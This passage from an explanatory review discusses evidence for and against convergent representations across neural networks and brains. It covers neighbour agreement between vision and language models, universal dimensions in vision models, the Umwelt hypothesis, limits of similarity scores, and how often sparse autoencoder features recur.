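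They then gave each shared neighbour or link less weight when the two models disagreed about its length. If the distances are $d_1$ and $d_2$, after scaling to a common range, the weight is

$$e^{-|\log d_1 - \log d_2|/\tau}$$

where a smaller $\tau$ is stricter. The table shows how much of the original agreement remained.

| $\tau$ | Weight if distances differ by 10% | Agreement left, neighbours | Agreement left, global links |
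|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | less than 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The fall is unsurprising, since at the strictest of these settings even a 10% mismatch counts as almost total disagreement. The figures suggest that distances typically differ by roughly 10 to 20%. The improvement with model ability also flattened as the test became stricter, which is more informative. Better models agree more about which samples belong together, but it is much less clear that they agree more about how far apart the samples are.

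The measured agreement between vision and language models also depends on the number of samples. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) increased the collection from which neighbours are drawn from 1,024 samples to 15 million, and the share of common neighbours among the nearest ten fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The lower figure is still far above chance. The largest collection came from a different source, but two vision models compared in the same way kept their agreement as the collection grew. In a small collection, a car may have the same nearest neighbour in both models because there is only one other car. In a large one, its nearest neighbour in the vision model can be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it is a caption about the same make.

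When Koepke and colleagues set the neighbourhood at 1% of the collection, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable as the collection grew. Gröger's analysis used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so the "local" agreement it found probably reflects broad categories. Agreement had been reported to rise with language models' ability, but this rise levelled off in newer models. Vision and language models seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

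### Dimensions shared by vision networks

In *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation* (2025), Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from vision networks with different architectures and tasks, and measured how well the other networks could predict each one. The most widely shared dimensions also matched human fMRI responses best. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of them barely changed its representational similarity to the brain. This suggests that much of the measured match between vision networks and brains depends little on any network's particular design. The result does not show that the human visual cortex uses only ten dimensions, because fMRI blurs fine distinctions.

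Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, with Bonner among them, asked what the shared dimensions contain. They showed 22,248 pictures of objects to 162 models and calculated the similarity of every pair of pictures near the end of each model. They then approximated each table of similarities $S$ as

$$S \approx WW^{\mathsf T}, \qquad W \ge 0$$

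where each of the 50 columns of $W$ is a dimension that lists how strongly every picture belongs to it. Since all the lists refer to the same pictures, the team could pair dimensions from different models one to one. The average match with the other models, corrected for chance, gives a dimension's universality score.

The highest score was 0.54, while repeated analyses of one model typically agreed at 0.84. People who looked at the top pictures found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal. The recurring dimensions mostly grouped objects by kind, such as animals or food. Models with higher average scores also better predicted activity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex (correlation 0.74) and human judgments of similarity (0.76).

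These shared categories are a different kind of evidence from Gabor filters, which appear in a network's early layers rather than its late ones. They are also only part of what the models represent. Dimensions specific to one model contributed as much to its similarity structure as the universal ones did, and Mahner and colleagues describe the convergence as far from complete.

Mahner and colleagues found that architecture, size and accuracy did not explain which models had more universal dimensions, and they conclude that no single design choice does. Some of their comparisons, however, suggest that broad training matters. Networks that each learned one narrow visual task had average universality scores between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the kind of task, compared with a median of 0.22 for all the models. A network trained only on faces scored 0.056, about half as much as similar networks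 trained on varied objects. Further training to match human judgments raised the score in eight of nine models. The shared dimensions may therefore be those that matter for recognising the things people photograph and name.

### The Umwelt hypothesis

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) proposes, as a general explanation, that two systems share representations where their constraints overlap and differ elsewhere. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used "Umwelt" for the part of the world that an animal can sense and act on. A bee's Umwelt, for example, includes ultraviolet markings on flowers that humans cannot see. The paper extends the term to networks, whose Umwelt depends on their data, architecture and training objective.

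The main disagreement with the Platonic hypothesis is over how to interpret differences between systems' representations. Bosch and colleagues argue that many differences are systematic and useful, whereas on a strong reading of universality, a representation that other good systems lack is an error or a sign of incomplete learning. Species differ in ways that suit how they live, and image classifiers tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape. Bosch and colleagues also argue that the evidence for universality comes from a narrow sample, because researchers train vision models on pictures that people took, to recognise categories that people named, and then compare the models with human brains.

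Differences between species are weaker evidence against Huh's hypothesis than Bosch and colleagues suggest. Huh and colleagues limit their claim to systems that perform well on many tasks and receive rich data, which excludes bees. The criticism that the sampled models are human-centred is more serious, because studying them cannot separate features of the world from features of human interests.

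The Umwelt hypothesis counts so many things as constraints, including data, bodies, goals and energy use, that someone could explain any result afterward by naming a constraint the systems share. It becomes testable when researchers predict the effect of changing a constraint before they change it. Bosch and colleagues recommend training models on data, senses and objectives far from the human ones to see where agreement ends. Some experiments on wave-like codes already change a constraint on a small scale, such as the switch from base 10 to base 15 in Fu's addition networks.

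Mathematical work on world models also supports only limited convergence. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies machines with hidden states that receive actions and produce observations. One such machine alternates between outputting 0 and 1, and pauses on command. It needs only two hidden states. A machine with four can behave identically, and merging its redundant states gives the two-state machine. But for some behaviours, machines that do the same thing have no common simplification, even an approximate one.

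Cifuentes proves that convergence does hold for machines whose state is a vector and whose updates are all linear. If two such machines behave almost alike and neither has unnecessary dimensions, both map onto the same simplest machine with a small error. But this simplest machine is unique only up to a linear change of coordinates, which can stretch a circle into an ellipse, so the theorem doesn't determine tuning curves or distances. It also doesn't show that training produces machines without unnecessary dimensions.

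### What a high similarity score leaves open

Very different systems can receive high similarity scores. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and reports a CKA of 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained ones. It attributes much of the similarity to architecture rather than learning. The input probably contributes too, since almost any network, even one with random weights, will represent two texts similarly if they share many words. In Mahner's study of vision models, by contrast, untrained networks scored near zero, because that measure matches individual dimensions and corrects for chance. Among the trained language models, similar representations also coincided with disagreement on reasoning tasks.

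Flexible comparisons such as regression can also hide differences, and Bosch and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to see which features of a model matter. Averages can hide differences too, because two models can reach the same average by predicting different images well.

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued more broadly that a network can predict brain activity for a set of natural images without using the same features as the brain. Shape and texture are usually correlated in photographs, so a network that recognises elephants by their skin can predict the activity of neurons that respond to their outline. Bowers and colleagues recommended experiments that vary one property at a time, for example by filling an elephant's outline with the texture of a cat. They noted that networks fail many tests of this kind.

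Some of the published replies defended the models. Tal Golan and colleagues answered that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses about the brain, so the failure of one network does not discredit the approach. James DiCarlo and colleagues argued that progress requires models that work on any image and a common set of tests, to which critics can add. These replies justify continuing to build and compare networks. But the problem with inference remains, because if shape and texture go together in a test set, researchers cannot tell from it which of them a network uses, however many models they compare.

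Philosophers call a version of this problem the disjunction problem. A frog snaps at flies and at small dark pellets, so its detector might represent flies, flies and pellets, or anything small and dark. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on covariance, including those behind the Platonic hypothesis, cannot solve this problem. Two networks may agree because both track the same object or because both track something that merely accompanies it. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), researchers have not agreed on what the representations are supposed to converge to.

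*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reasons that if the Platonic hypothesis is true and brains share the ideal representation, then models should match brain data better when they are larger, are trained on more tasks, or combine images with text. Bosch and colleagues cite work in which better-performing models did not always match brain data better, and note that the match rarely reaches the limit set by noise in the recordings.

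### Recurring neurons and features in language models

Interpretability researchers describe smaller parts of networks, so they need to know whether those parts recur from one network to another. In 2023 Amil Dravid and colleagues reported "Rosetta neurons", units that respond to the same visual patterns in a range of vision models. Individual neurons recur less in language models. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens of text to compare GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. Only 1 to 5% of the neurons had close counterparts in all the other models. Many of these had a clear role, such as responding to a particular letter or to a token's position. GPT-2 was already an old, small model, so the percentage may not apply to current ones.

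One explanation for the low figure is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. Sparse autoencoders try to recover such features. For a population state $\mathbf{h}$, the method calculates feature strengths $\mathbf{s}$ and a reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$:

$$\mathbf{s} = \max(0,\, W_1\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_1), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_2\,\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}_2$$

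In the basic version, training minimises

$$\|\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2 + \beta\sum_i s_i$$

which is almost the cost that Olshausen and Field used for photographs, with the activity of a network in place of an image patch. An autoencoder gets the strengths from a single weighted sum instead of searching for the best ones, which is much faster.

Early results suggested that similar features recur across networks. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that features from two small transformers with different random seeds matched better than the transformers' neurons did. In 2024 Michael Lan and colleagues paired features from different language models by their activity and found that the paired features were arranged more similarly than randomly paired ones, especially in the middle layers. This is evidence that the models partly share a geometry, though the pairing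 favours features that have a counterpart in the other model.

In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose showed that the features depend heavily on the autoencoder's random seed. They trained sparse autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same activity in Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and only about 30% of the features appeared in both runs. Autoencoders with the basic sparsity penalty were more consistent than a newer type that keeps a fixed number of features active. Paulo and Belrose advise treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activity, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

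The features found also depend on the size of the autoencoder. Patrick Leask and colleagues found in 2025 that larger autoencoders add some features that smaller ones miss and divide others more finely. When they applied a second autoencoder to the features of the first, it split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". There may be no correct size. Sparse coding of photographs has the same problem, since its features also depend on the number of units.

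An interpretable feature also does not prove that the network learned something. In another study from 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The resulting features scored about as well on automated measures of interpretability as those from trained transformers. Some of the apparent structure must come from the text or from the method. A low rate of recurrence is equally ambiguous, because two networks can share a feature that the autoencoder finds in only one of them.

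### Applying a finding to another network

A feature found in one network is a good reason to look for it in another, especially if the two learned from similar data under similar limits. Researchers found counterparts of InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors in this way. Broad categories of objects are also likely to recur in vision models with varied training. Predictions that a finding will recur become less reliable as the finding becomes more specific. In modular addition, for example, the exact frequencies and the method of adding both varied between networks.

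Researchers can establish that features in two networks have similar tuning by presenting the same inputs to both and comparing the best match with the best match found after shuffling the inputs. A claim about mechanism also needs an intervention in the second network, such as removing the feature and checking whether the predicted behaviour changes. For example, a tool that detects deception from one language model's activity needs this kind of check in another model, even if the two models are very similar by CKA.

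Failing to find a known feature in a new network is harder to interpret than finding it. The feature may be absent, the network may spread it over several units, or the researcher may be using the wrong coordinates, as in the first analyses of modular multiplication.
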